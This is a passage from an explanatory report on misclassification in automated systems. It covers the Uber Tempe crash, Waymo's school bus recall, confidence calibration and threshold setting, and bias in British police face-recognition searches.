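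The class determined how the software predicted the object's path. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and adjusted the prediction using the object's tracking history, the record of its earlier positions. It treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

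Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its tracking history. The simplest prediction of where an object will be after t seconds is

predicted position = current position + velocity × t,

and calculating a velocity from positions takes at least two of them. After each change of class the software had only one, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was.

### The last six seconds

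According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 44 mph on a street with working streetlights at 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | None |
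| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
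| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The car had slowed slightly only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

Judging by the lane widths, she was walking at about 1.7 metres per second. When the software changed her label to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, she was therefore about 4.4 metres to the side of the point where the car would hit her. The software had just discarded her tracking history, so it predicted that she would stay there instead of continuing into the car's path.

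Even a steady label might not have saved her. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software had kept the same class long enough to use some history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as it would for most vehicles and bicycles. It needed either the right class or a prediction that gave more weight to her sideways movement.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. When it detected one, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

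If the danger remained after that second, the software braked hard only when doing so within those two limits could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began slowing the vehicle gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

The limit on how quickly braking could increase may have mattered more than the much-discussed one-second delay. At 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its full braking of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. Even if it had started braking at once, it would have hit her at roughly 35 mph, going by the recorded speeds, so removing the delay alone would have achieved little. If it had braked at once under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been roughly 23 mph.

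### Which failures were avoidable

The perception error was that the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB calls object identification a challenging task for any automated driving system, and a person walking beside a bicycle at night may have been especially hard to classify in 2018. But the NTSB's explanation is not entirely consistent. In one passage, it says the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk, which would make the wrong label a result of the design. In another, it says the software could identify pedestrians but did not account for the possibility that they might cross there.

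The other failures were design choices, and Uber had reason to expect people crossing away from crosswalks. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators said they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber had trained them for it. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

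Volvo later simulated what its disabled system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. It avoided the collision in 17 variations, partly because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the system was designed to protect pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, about the speed of the car. However, when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, tested a car of the same model on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car similarly avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

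By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had made several changes:

- The software kept an object's tracking history when its class changed.
- It treated crossing away from a crosswalk as something a pedestrian might do.
- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked even if that could only reduce the force of an impact.
- Volvo's warning and braking system stayed on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands.

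Uber replayed the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. That version classified the woman correctly from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It began braking more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because Uber ran the test itself on a case its engineers already knew. The software also contained other changes, so the test does not show which change mattered most, nor does it show how the software would handle other people with bicycles.

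Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped suppressing braking. Its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash, so the same might not hold at higher speeds.

Even so, most of the design failures meet this report's standard for avoidable error. Uber made specific changes within nine months, and tests suggest that these would have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. The evidence that the wrong label was avoidable is weaker. Better software recognised her six months later, but that does not show that Uber could have had such software in March.

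### The operator's part in the crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

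The software's failures still matter despite this finding, because Uber had made the operator its main safeguard in emergencies. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk inadequately, supervising operators poorly and failing to guard against people's tendency to stop watching automation that rarely fails. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, but better software could have prevented it even though the operator was distracted.

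### Keeping an object's history and its possible classes

Engineers can preserve an object's motion history by storing its position and velocity separately from its class. The tracking software predicts where each known object should be in the next frame, then matches new detections to the nearest predictions, whatever their labels. In Tempe, the woman would have remained one object moving sideways at 1.7 metres per second, even as her label changed. But if a person steps out from behind a parked car, the software may match the person to the car and start with the car's speed of zero.

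Passing on all the class probabilities, instead of only the top label, prevents a close call between classes from becoming a firm prediction. The chance that an object will enter the car's path is

P(enters path) = Σ_k p_k × q_k,

where p_k is the probability that the object belongs to class k and q_k is the chance that an object of that class would enter the path. Suppose the classifier gives "vehicle" 0.5, "bicycle" 0.3 and "pedestrian" 0.2, and the chances of entering the path are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.6. The total is 0.14, whereas software that used only the top label, "vehicle", would calculate 0.01. The higher figure could justify slowing down early and gently. This works only if the probabilities are reasonably calibrated. If the classifier had given "pedestrian" 0.001, the total would have stayed close to the figures for vehicles and bicycles.

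Smoothing reduces the switching itself by averaging the class probabilities over time. For example, in each frame the software could calculate

new average = 0.8 × old average + 0.2 × latest probability.

If the average for "vehicle" is 0.9 and one frame gives 0.1, the average drops only to 0.74 and the label stays the same. The disadvantage is delay. If the object really isn't a vehicle and every later frame also gives 0.1, the average takes four frames to fall below 0.5. At ten frames per second, a car travelling at 44 mph covers 8 metres in that time.

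Smoothing alone would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash. The label was never "pedestrian", so the average would most likely have settled on "vehicle" or "bicycle", and the software would have predicted travel along the left lane. Keeping the motion history addresses the failure more directly, because it works even when every label is wrong.

### Braking for anything solid, and combining sensors

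A car doesn't need to identify an object to avoid hitting it. Class-independent braking uses sensor measurements to find occupied space, predicts whether the car will reach it, and calculates the time to collision:

time to collision = distance / closing speed.

The car brakes if the time or distance left is close to what it needs to stop. Uber's software had a partial version of this rule, which treated an "other" object as an obstacle if it was directly in the car's path. But the software treated such objects as stationary, so it did not react to the woman until she was partly in the car's lane, 1.5 seconds before impact. The rule has to account for an object's direction of travel as well as its position.

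Labels still help a system predict what an object will do next. A person at the kerb and a post take up similar amounts of space, but only the person might step into the road. A system that brakes for anything in its path may brake for a drifting plastic bag or a cloud of steam, so it needs sensors that can distinguish solid obstacles from harmless ones.

The system also has to detect the obstacle early enough for the car to stop. Braking distance is v² / 2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration, so it grows with the square of the speed. At 9 m/s², roughly what police calculated for the Volvo on that road, a car needs 21 metres to stop from 44 mph and 62 metres from 75 mph, plus the distance it covers before the brakes take effect. Volvo's simulated system recognised the pedestrian as a hazard from 50 metres, which would be too late to stop from 75 mph.

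The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two such failures. In 2024, two Fords using BlueCruise, a hands-free driving mode, hit stationary cars at over 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The NTSB concluded that the Fords' collision avoidance systems likely could not handle these situations at highway speed and at night.

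Combining sensors helps most when they fail in different conditions. Suppose a camera misses 10% of pedestrians, lidar misses 5%, and their errors are independent. If the car reacts to either sensor, it misses 0.5%, but it also reacts to the false alarms of both. If it reacts only when both detect a pedestrian, it has far fewer false alarms but misses 14.5%. Shared errors reduce the benefit, as they do in ensembles of classifiers. Heavy rain, for example, affects cameras and lidar together.

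The Tempe recordings show how much sensors can differ. The woman becomes visible in the forward camera's video about 2 seconds before impact, while lidar, which supplies its own light, had detected her 3 seconds earlier. Uber's fusion software ranked some tracking methods above others and favoured recent detections. When lidar detected her 0.4 seconds after radar, the software treated her as a new object with no known speed, even though radar had already provided an estimate. Radar is best at measuring movement towards or away from the car, so its estimate of her speed across the road may have been poor, but its record of her position could still have helped.

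Having several sensors doesn't guarantee good detection. Ford's system combines camera and radar data to detect and classify objects, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, found limitations in how it detected stationary vehicles. Such systems commonly have difficulty with stationary vehicles because bridges and road signs also return stationary radar signals, and software often discounts those signals to avoid false alarms.

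### Faults and insufficient performance

The NTSB notes that Uber's software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a safety check that looked only for broken parts would have found nothing wrong. The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, including software faults. It assumes the vehicle is safe as long as these systems do what their designers intended.

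ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that remain when nothing has broken. It calls their causes functional insufficiencies, of which there are two kinds. An insufficiency of specification means the designers did not require the right behaviour, as when Uber's design left out people who cross away from a crosswalk. A performance insufficiency means a component does not do its task well enough, as when the software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. The standard mentions machine learning and the rules used to combine sensors.

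The standard treats these insufficiencies separately from systematic faults because they need different remedies, though it acknowledges that they could be classed as such. Engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a weakness, and judge whether the car's response is acceptable. If it isn't, they can improve the system, restrict where it operates, or change how it hands control to a person. They then test the system in known and unknown scenarios and continue to monitor it on the road. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention.

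A performance insufficiency may be an irreducible error, a method limit or an avoidable error. The main test under the standard is whether the remaining risk is reasonable, so a company can't dismiss a hazard by showing that no better classifier exists. It may have to make its vehicles drive more slowly or keep them off certain roads instead.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes an empty driverless taxi that detected flood water it might not be able to cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car slowed down but drove on, so the failure was in its response to a hazard it had detected. Until it had a permanent fix, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

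### Waymo and the school buses

In a better-documented case, Waymo cars began in September 2025 to pass school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cars stopped or began to stop for the buses, but some then drove on too early.

Waymo's software included a rule against blocking priority vehicles, such as school buses. The rule had not made cars move off while waiting for a school bus until a software release dated August 20 changed how they predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The rule against blocking took precedence over the rule to wait, so the car moved off.

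Waymo found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. The new software no longer prioritised clearing the way over waiting for the bus. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour, but no collisions.

As in Tempe, the sensors detected what mattered, but a fixed rule turned an uncertain judgement about the scene into a dangerous action. But the filing does not attribute the behaviour to misclassifying a school bus. The software misjudged whether the Waymo car was in the way, so a better object classifier would probably not have helped. Giving the stop signal priority addressed the failure because a wrong prediction could no longer override the signal.

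The update did not prevent all such incidents. According to the NTSB, in January 2026 a Waymo car prompted a remote worker to say whether a vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus.

Rivian reported that a wrong object label contributed to a collision. In May 2025, one of its cars was in stop-and-go traffic using Highway Assist, which steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V585* (2025), the software misclassified something at very low speed, the driver also failed to brake, and the car hit the vehicle ahead at 6 mph. Nobody was hurt. Rivian changed how the software classifies objects in those circumstances and recalled 24,214 vehicles. The filing omits what the software mistook for what, and whether the car now brakes for an obstacle it cannot identify. If it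 does not, another misclassification could lead to a similar collision.

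## Confidence scores and where to set the threshold

Most perception systems act on a classification only if its confidence score exceeds a threshold. A threshold that is too high makes the system discard correct classifications, while one that is too low produces more false alarms than the people or software responding to them can handle. To choose a threshold, engineers need to know how often classifications with a given score are right and how much harm each kind of error does. British police chiefs faced this choice in 2024, when they raised the threshold of a biased face search and lowered it again a month later.

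### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance

Softmax guarantees only that the scores are positive and sum to 1. Training pushes them towards true probabilities, but it does this on the training images, which a large network can memorise.

Suppose a two-class classifier scores the correct class 2 points above the other on every training image. It makes no errors on these images, its confidence is 0.88, and its loss is 0.13 per image. Doubling the weights of the final layer doubles the lead to 4 points. The predictions stay the same, but the confidence rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02, so training keeps pushing the scores up. If the classifier is right on 88% of new images, the original confidence of 0.88 was accurate and 0.98 is too high.

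Guo, Pleiss and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2017 with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They compared how a small network design from 1998 and a much deeper one from 2016 classified photographs into 100 classes. The older network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy of about 55%. The newer network was more accurate, at about 69%, but its average confidence was far higher than that.

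### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort a model's answers on labelled test images into ranges of confidence, called bins, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. The table shows a made-up example with 1,000 answers.

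| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.09, or 9%. For the deep network on 100 classes, Guo and colleagues measured 16.5%.

A low ECE can hide serious errors because each bin mixes different kinds of object. Suppose a bin with an average confidence of 0.8 holds equal numbers of answers about vehicles and cyclists. If 95% of the vehicle answers and 65% of the cyclist answers are right, the bin's accuracy is 80% and its gap is zero, although the scores for cyclists are much too high. To detect this, engineers have to calculate the calibration error for cyclists separately.

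### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest common repair. It divides every raw score by the same number T, the temperature, before softmax:

p_k = exp(s_k / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T).

A temperature above 1 brings the scores closer together, and one below 1 spreads them apart. Engineers apply the method in four steps:

1. They set aside labelled images that the model did not see in training.
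2. They run the model on these images and store the raw scores.
3. They search for the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss on the stored scores, leaving the model's weights unchanged.
4. They fix T and measure the calibration error on another set of labelled images.

The classifier in the example leads by 4 but is right 88% of the time, so the loss is lowest when its confidence equals 0.88. For that, the lead after dividing by T must be log(0.88 / 0.12) = 1.99, so T is about 2.

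In the junction example from the start of this report, the raw scores were 3.2 for "cyclist", 5.1 for "pedestrian" and −1.7 for "vehicle". With T = 2, the confidence in "pedestrian" drops from 0.87 to 0.70 and the confidence in "cyclist" rises from 0.13 to 0.27. The system still reports a pedestrian, because dividing all scores by the same positive number never changes their order. The method therefore can't correct wrong answers, but it can make the confidence score a better guide to how likely an answer is to be wrong.

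Temperature scaling worked well for the networks of 2017. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, from 9.2% to 1.9% on bird species and from 5.5% to 1.9% on ImageNet. But a single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident about cyclists and underconfident about vehicles, because it shifts confidence for both in the same direction.

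### Newer models and unfamiliar conditions

Larger models are not necessarily more overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that some of the newest and most accurate image models at the time, including Vision Transformers, were also among the best calibrated.

With CLIP and similar models, the confidence depends on the list of names that the user supplies. Suppose an image's similarity is 0.27 to "cyclist" and 0.25 to "pedestrian". CLIP multiplies each similarity by a constant, here 100, before applying the softmax, so the confidence in "cyclist" is 0.88. If the user adds "person riding a bike", and it also has a similarity of 0.27, the confidence in "cyclist" falls to 0.47, although the image has not changed. The constant works like a temperature of 1/100. It was learned in training for matching captions to images,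 not for the user's list.

*An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found that these models are often poorly calibrated as released. Temperature scaling consistently improved their calibration, even when the temperature was fitted on a different kind of image or a different list of classes, and it needed only a few labelled examples.

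A chatbot that accepts images can also state its confidence in words, such as "90% sure". It generates that figure as text rather than calculating it from the model's internal scores with a formula. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that vision-language models' stated confidence was often notably miscalibrated. Models that reasoned with the images before answering were better calibrated. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so a company would need to measure the calibration of the model it uses.

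Distribution shift can make well-calibrated scores wrong. In the idealised case used earlier, with equal numbers of pedestrians and cyclists, a measurement of 2 gives "cyclist" a confidence of 0.88, and 88% of objects with that measurement are cyclists. If a new camera adds 1 to every measurement, the averages become 1 for pedestrians and 3 for cyclists. A measurement of 2 is now halfway between them, so the chance of a cyclist is 50%, but the classifier still gives 0.88.

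A temperature chosen with the old camera's images can't account for this. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) distorted test images by increasing amounts and found that calibration worsened as the distortion grew, even for models with temperature scaling. The calibration of ensembles worsened less. Tu and colleagues may have found more encouraging results because CLIP's training was broader, so fewer kinds of image fall outside what it was trained on. Testing on a few hundred labelled pictures from the new site would show whether the old temperature still fits.

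### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Suppose a car's software estimates a probability p that a person is in its path. Let C_fa be the cost of a false alarm, meaning needless braking, and C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a person. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Braking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fa. The expected cost of driving on is p × C_miss. Braking is the cheaper choice when

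(1 − p) × C_fa < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01, and the car should brake even when there is probably nobody there. A two-class system that always acts on the likelier class therefore treats both errors as equally bad, even if its designers didn't intend that.

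A correct alarm may also have a cost, since even justified braking can cause a collision from behind. If C_hit is the cost of acting correctly, the threshold rises to C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss − C_hit). Some systems can also decline to answer, and Chow's rule covers that case.

The formula works only if p is a real probability. When misses are very harmful, low scores need to be well calibrated, which ECE hardly measures. Suppose the true chance of a person is 2% but the software estimates 0.5%. The gap of 1.5 percentage points would barely change an average, but it puts the estimate below a 1% threshold, so the car doesn't brake.

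Engineers can also set a threshold without probabilities. They run the system on labelled examples, count the false alarms and misses at each possible threshold, weight each count by the harm that type of error does, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. The examples must contain the classes in the same proportions as they occur where the system will be used, or the engineers must reweight the counts to match. Otherwise the chosen threshold can be badly wrong, particularly when the object is rare.

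### When the target is rare

Suppose a firearm detector processes a million video clips, 10 of which show a gun. Its recall is 90%, so it flags 9 of those 10. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 clips without a gun, so fewer than 1% of the clips it flags show a gun.

In general, with base rate π, recall r and false-positive rate f,

precision = r × π / [r × π + f × (1 − π)].

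For half of the alerts on a rare object to be correct, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as recall times the base rate, which in this example is 0.0009%, or about 9 false alerts per million clips. A vendor could truthfully advertise the original detector as more than 99.8% accurate, because nearly all the clips show no gun and the detector raises no alert on almost all of those.

The usefulness of such a detector depends on how people respond to its alerts. By the cost rule, acting on an alert that is right 9 times in 1,009 makes sense only if a miss is at least 111 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true when a guard just looks at the clip for ten seconds, but it is much harder to defend when armed police enter a school. A system can therefore use two thresholds, a low one for asking someone to look and a high one for calling the police.

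Most alerts can be right despite a low base rate if the false-positive rate is low enough. In live face recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. According to a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 at a threshold of 0.6, and 2,067 of them were true. The false-positive rate was 0.0003%, which implies that the cameras scanned more than 3 million faces. Only about one face in 1,600 produced a true alert, but 99.5% of the alerts were right. The figures don't include wanted people who walked past without an alert, so the recall is unknown.

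High precision also doesn't guarantee that a system finds anyone. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that railway police in London spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition.

### The test of the British police face search

British police also use face recognition after a crime. They take a picture of an unknown person, from a security camera or a phone for example, and compare it with custody photographs in the Police National Database, which people had taken when police detained them. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the collection at about 19 million images and the number of searches at around 25,000 a month. (The Home Office is the British interior ministry.)

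Searches of this kind use similarity scores instead of softmax. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, scores how similar each pair of faces is, and returns the most similar custody photographs as candidates. Many people in crime-scene pictures have no photograph in the database. Without a threshold, a search for such a person still returns candidates, all of them wrong.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, for the Home Office. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets to search about 180,000 images, nearly all of them custody photographs from London. The images included roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women. The collection contained the volunteer's own custody-style photograph in 3,513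 searches and lacked it in another 3,914.

With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. The right person came second in two others, and the software could not process the face in the remaining one. The next table shows the results with thresholds. "Found" is the share of the first set of searches that returned the right person. The other columns give the false-positive rate, the share of the second set that returned anyone.

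| Threshold | Found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The counts can be used to choose a threshold as described above. Suppose half of 1,000 searches are for people in the database. At 0.85, the software misses 13 people and returns a false match in 1 search. At 0.80, it misses 5 and returns false matches in 13 or 14. If a miss and a false match are equally bad, 0.85 is the best setting in the table. If a miss is 10 times as bad, 0.80 is best, and if it is 50 times as bad, 0.75 is best. If a false match is 100 times as bad as a miss, 0.90 is best. Much of the later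 dispute is about which of these ratios is right.

### Why one threshold affects groups differently

A threshold of 0.80 affects groups differently because their similarity scores are distributed differently. In this software, two different Black women tend to get a higher score than two different white men, so any given threshold falsely matches more pairs of Black women. The training data may have had too little variety in faces, which POST gives as a general cause of bias in face recognition. The laboratory measured the differences but did not investigate their cause.

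Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but at that threshold the software missed Black subjects most often. It found 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of white and 86.9% of Black subjects, and only 83.0% of Black men. A false match can make an innocent person in the database a suspect, whereas a miss mostly harms victims of crime, because the police may not identify an offender.

Age mattered too. At 0.80, the false-positive rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

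Some of these figures are imprecise. The 9.9% for Black women comes from 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. The 0.04% for white subjects has a standard error as large as the rate itself, which happens when all the false matches come from photographs of one person. News reports said Black women had nearly 100 times as many false positives as white women. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the ratio is very uncertain because its denominator is.

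The rates also can't be carried over directly to the police database, which is about 100 times larger than the test collection. If each comparison has the same small chance of a false match, f, then a search of N photographs returns at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N.

On that assumption, the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise from 0.2% to about 19% with 19 million photographs. The real increase is probably smaller, because false matches tend to involve the same few faces that resemble many others.

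The mix of people in the database also affects each group's false positives. False matches usually come from the same group as the person in the picture, and the test collection held 30,000 images of each group. If the police database mirrors the arrest figures that the National Physical Laboratory quotes, it has about 6 times as many images of Black women as the test collection and over 400 times as many of white men. False positives would then rise much more for white men than for Black women, and the ratio between the groups could shrink.

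The laboratory calculated how the mix of people the police search for affects who is wrongly listed. At a threshold of 0.70, when searches covered all groups equally, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates and white men 4%. When searches followed arrest numbers, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. White men would then be the largest group among the wrongly listed, but Black women would still be heavily overrepresented, since they account for only about 1% of those arrests.

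### The threshold that lasted a month

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, whose documents Wilding and Boffey obtained, ordered forces to use a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that the searches produced too few leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

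Police forces argued that the change had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and complained that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit". The Home Office adds that a candidate is only a lead, and that trained officers review every one before anyone acts on it. On this view, a false candidate takes up a few minutes of an officer's time, while a missed match may leave a rapist unidentified, so the cost rule favours a low threshold.

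Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, said that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that false matches harm the people wrongly identified and divert police resources. Critics' strongest point is that although a low threshold may save victims from harm, it puts the extra suspicion mainly on groups for whom the software is least reliable.

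The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how much useful information the police lost, because it counts right and wrong candidates together. Suppose the higher threshold was 0.90 and real searches behaved like the laboratory's. About 15 of every 100 searches would then be for someone in the database, and the higher threshold would find 14 of them. The police would have lost the matches from the other 42 searches, but only about 1 of those searches would have found the right person, and the other 41 would have returned only wrong candidates.

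However, the pictures police use are often much worse than the laboratory's photographs of volunteers, which were in focus and had about 200 pixels between the eyes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that inspectors found officers searching with blurred images and images containing several faces. According to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*, Scottish reviewers also judged a "sizeable portion" of custody photographs taken from 2019 to 2024 unusable for face matching. Blur lowers the right person's score, so the higher threshold may have removed many correct candidates as well.

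The police could have settled this with their own records. They could have taken several hundred old searches in which other evidence later identified the person, repeated them at both thresholds, and counted the correct and incorrect candidates returned at each. The documents that Wilding and Boffey describe contain no sign that the council did this before reversing its order.

The Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold the police now use. The Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the software returned the right person in over 99% of test searches. That fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, or none, and at 0.80 the differences between groups were already large. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), citing the police inspectorate, reports that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match, compared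 with the 14% under the stricter setting.

The documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, called the absence of known harm "more by luck than design" (APCC, 2025). The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had not known of the bias until late November.

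*The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) describes how police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a British Asian software engineer in Southampton, in January 2026 for a burglary more than 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. POST says that this type of face search contributed to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man that month. A single case can't show whether a higher threshold would have prevented the arrest.

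### Whether the disparity was avoidable

The Home Office has chosen a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia, and the laboratory tested it on the same volunteers' photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that the right person came first in all 3,513 searches with no threshold set. Idemia's scores use a different scale. The lowest score for a right person was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong person was 3,051, so any threshold between the two finds everyone and produces no false positives in any group.

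At thresholds outside that gap, error rates again differ between groups. At 2,010, which gives an overall false-positive rate of 5%, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although with so few volunteers this could be chance. At 7,727, the software found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men, a statistically significant difference. Some faces are therefore still harder to match with the new algorithm, but it scores right pairs so far above wrong ones that, on clear photographs, a threshold can be set to avoid the remaining differences.

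That margin will probably narrow in use. The most similar wrong face will often score higher among 19 million photographs than among 180,000, and blurred pictures will lower the scores of correct matches. A perfect result on an easy test also can't rule out small differences between groups. The 60 Black women probably accounted for about 600 of the searches without a true match. Zero false positives in 600 searches is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.5%, or more, since each woman appears in several searches. The test therefore doesn't establish that the algorithm is "without bias", as the Home Office described it.

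Even so, the results say a good deal about the cause of the old software's errors. The errors on the test photographs were not irreducible, because another algorithm told the same faces apart. By 2025, they were not a method limit either. (One pair of volunteers comes closer to an irreducible error. They were identical twins, and the old and new algorithms both gave the two of them a similarity score typical of a single person. The laboratory left comparisons between the twins out of the false-positive rates.)

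To call the disparity avoidable, we must also show that someone could have made an affordable change at the time. There were at least two candidates, one of which was upgrading the software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police version dates from 2020 and that Cognitec had since released several upgrades, up to version 5.9. In American government tests, the false match rate of Cognitec's algorithms for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% for a 2018 version to 0.5% for one submitted in 2024. Nobody has published a test of version 5.9 on the laboratory's photographs, so we don't know how much of the British disparity it would have removed.

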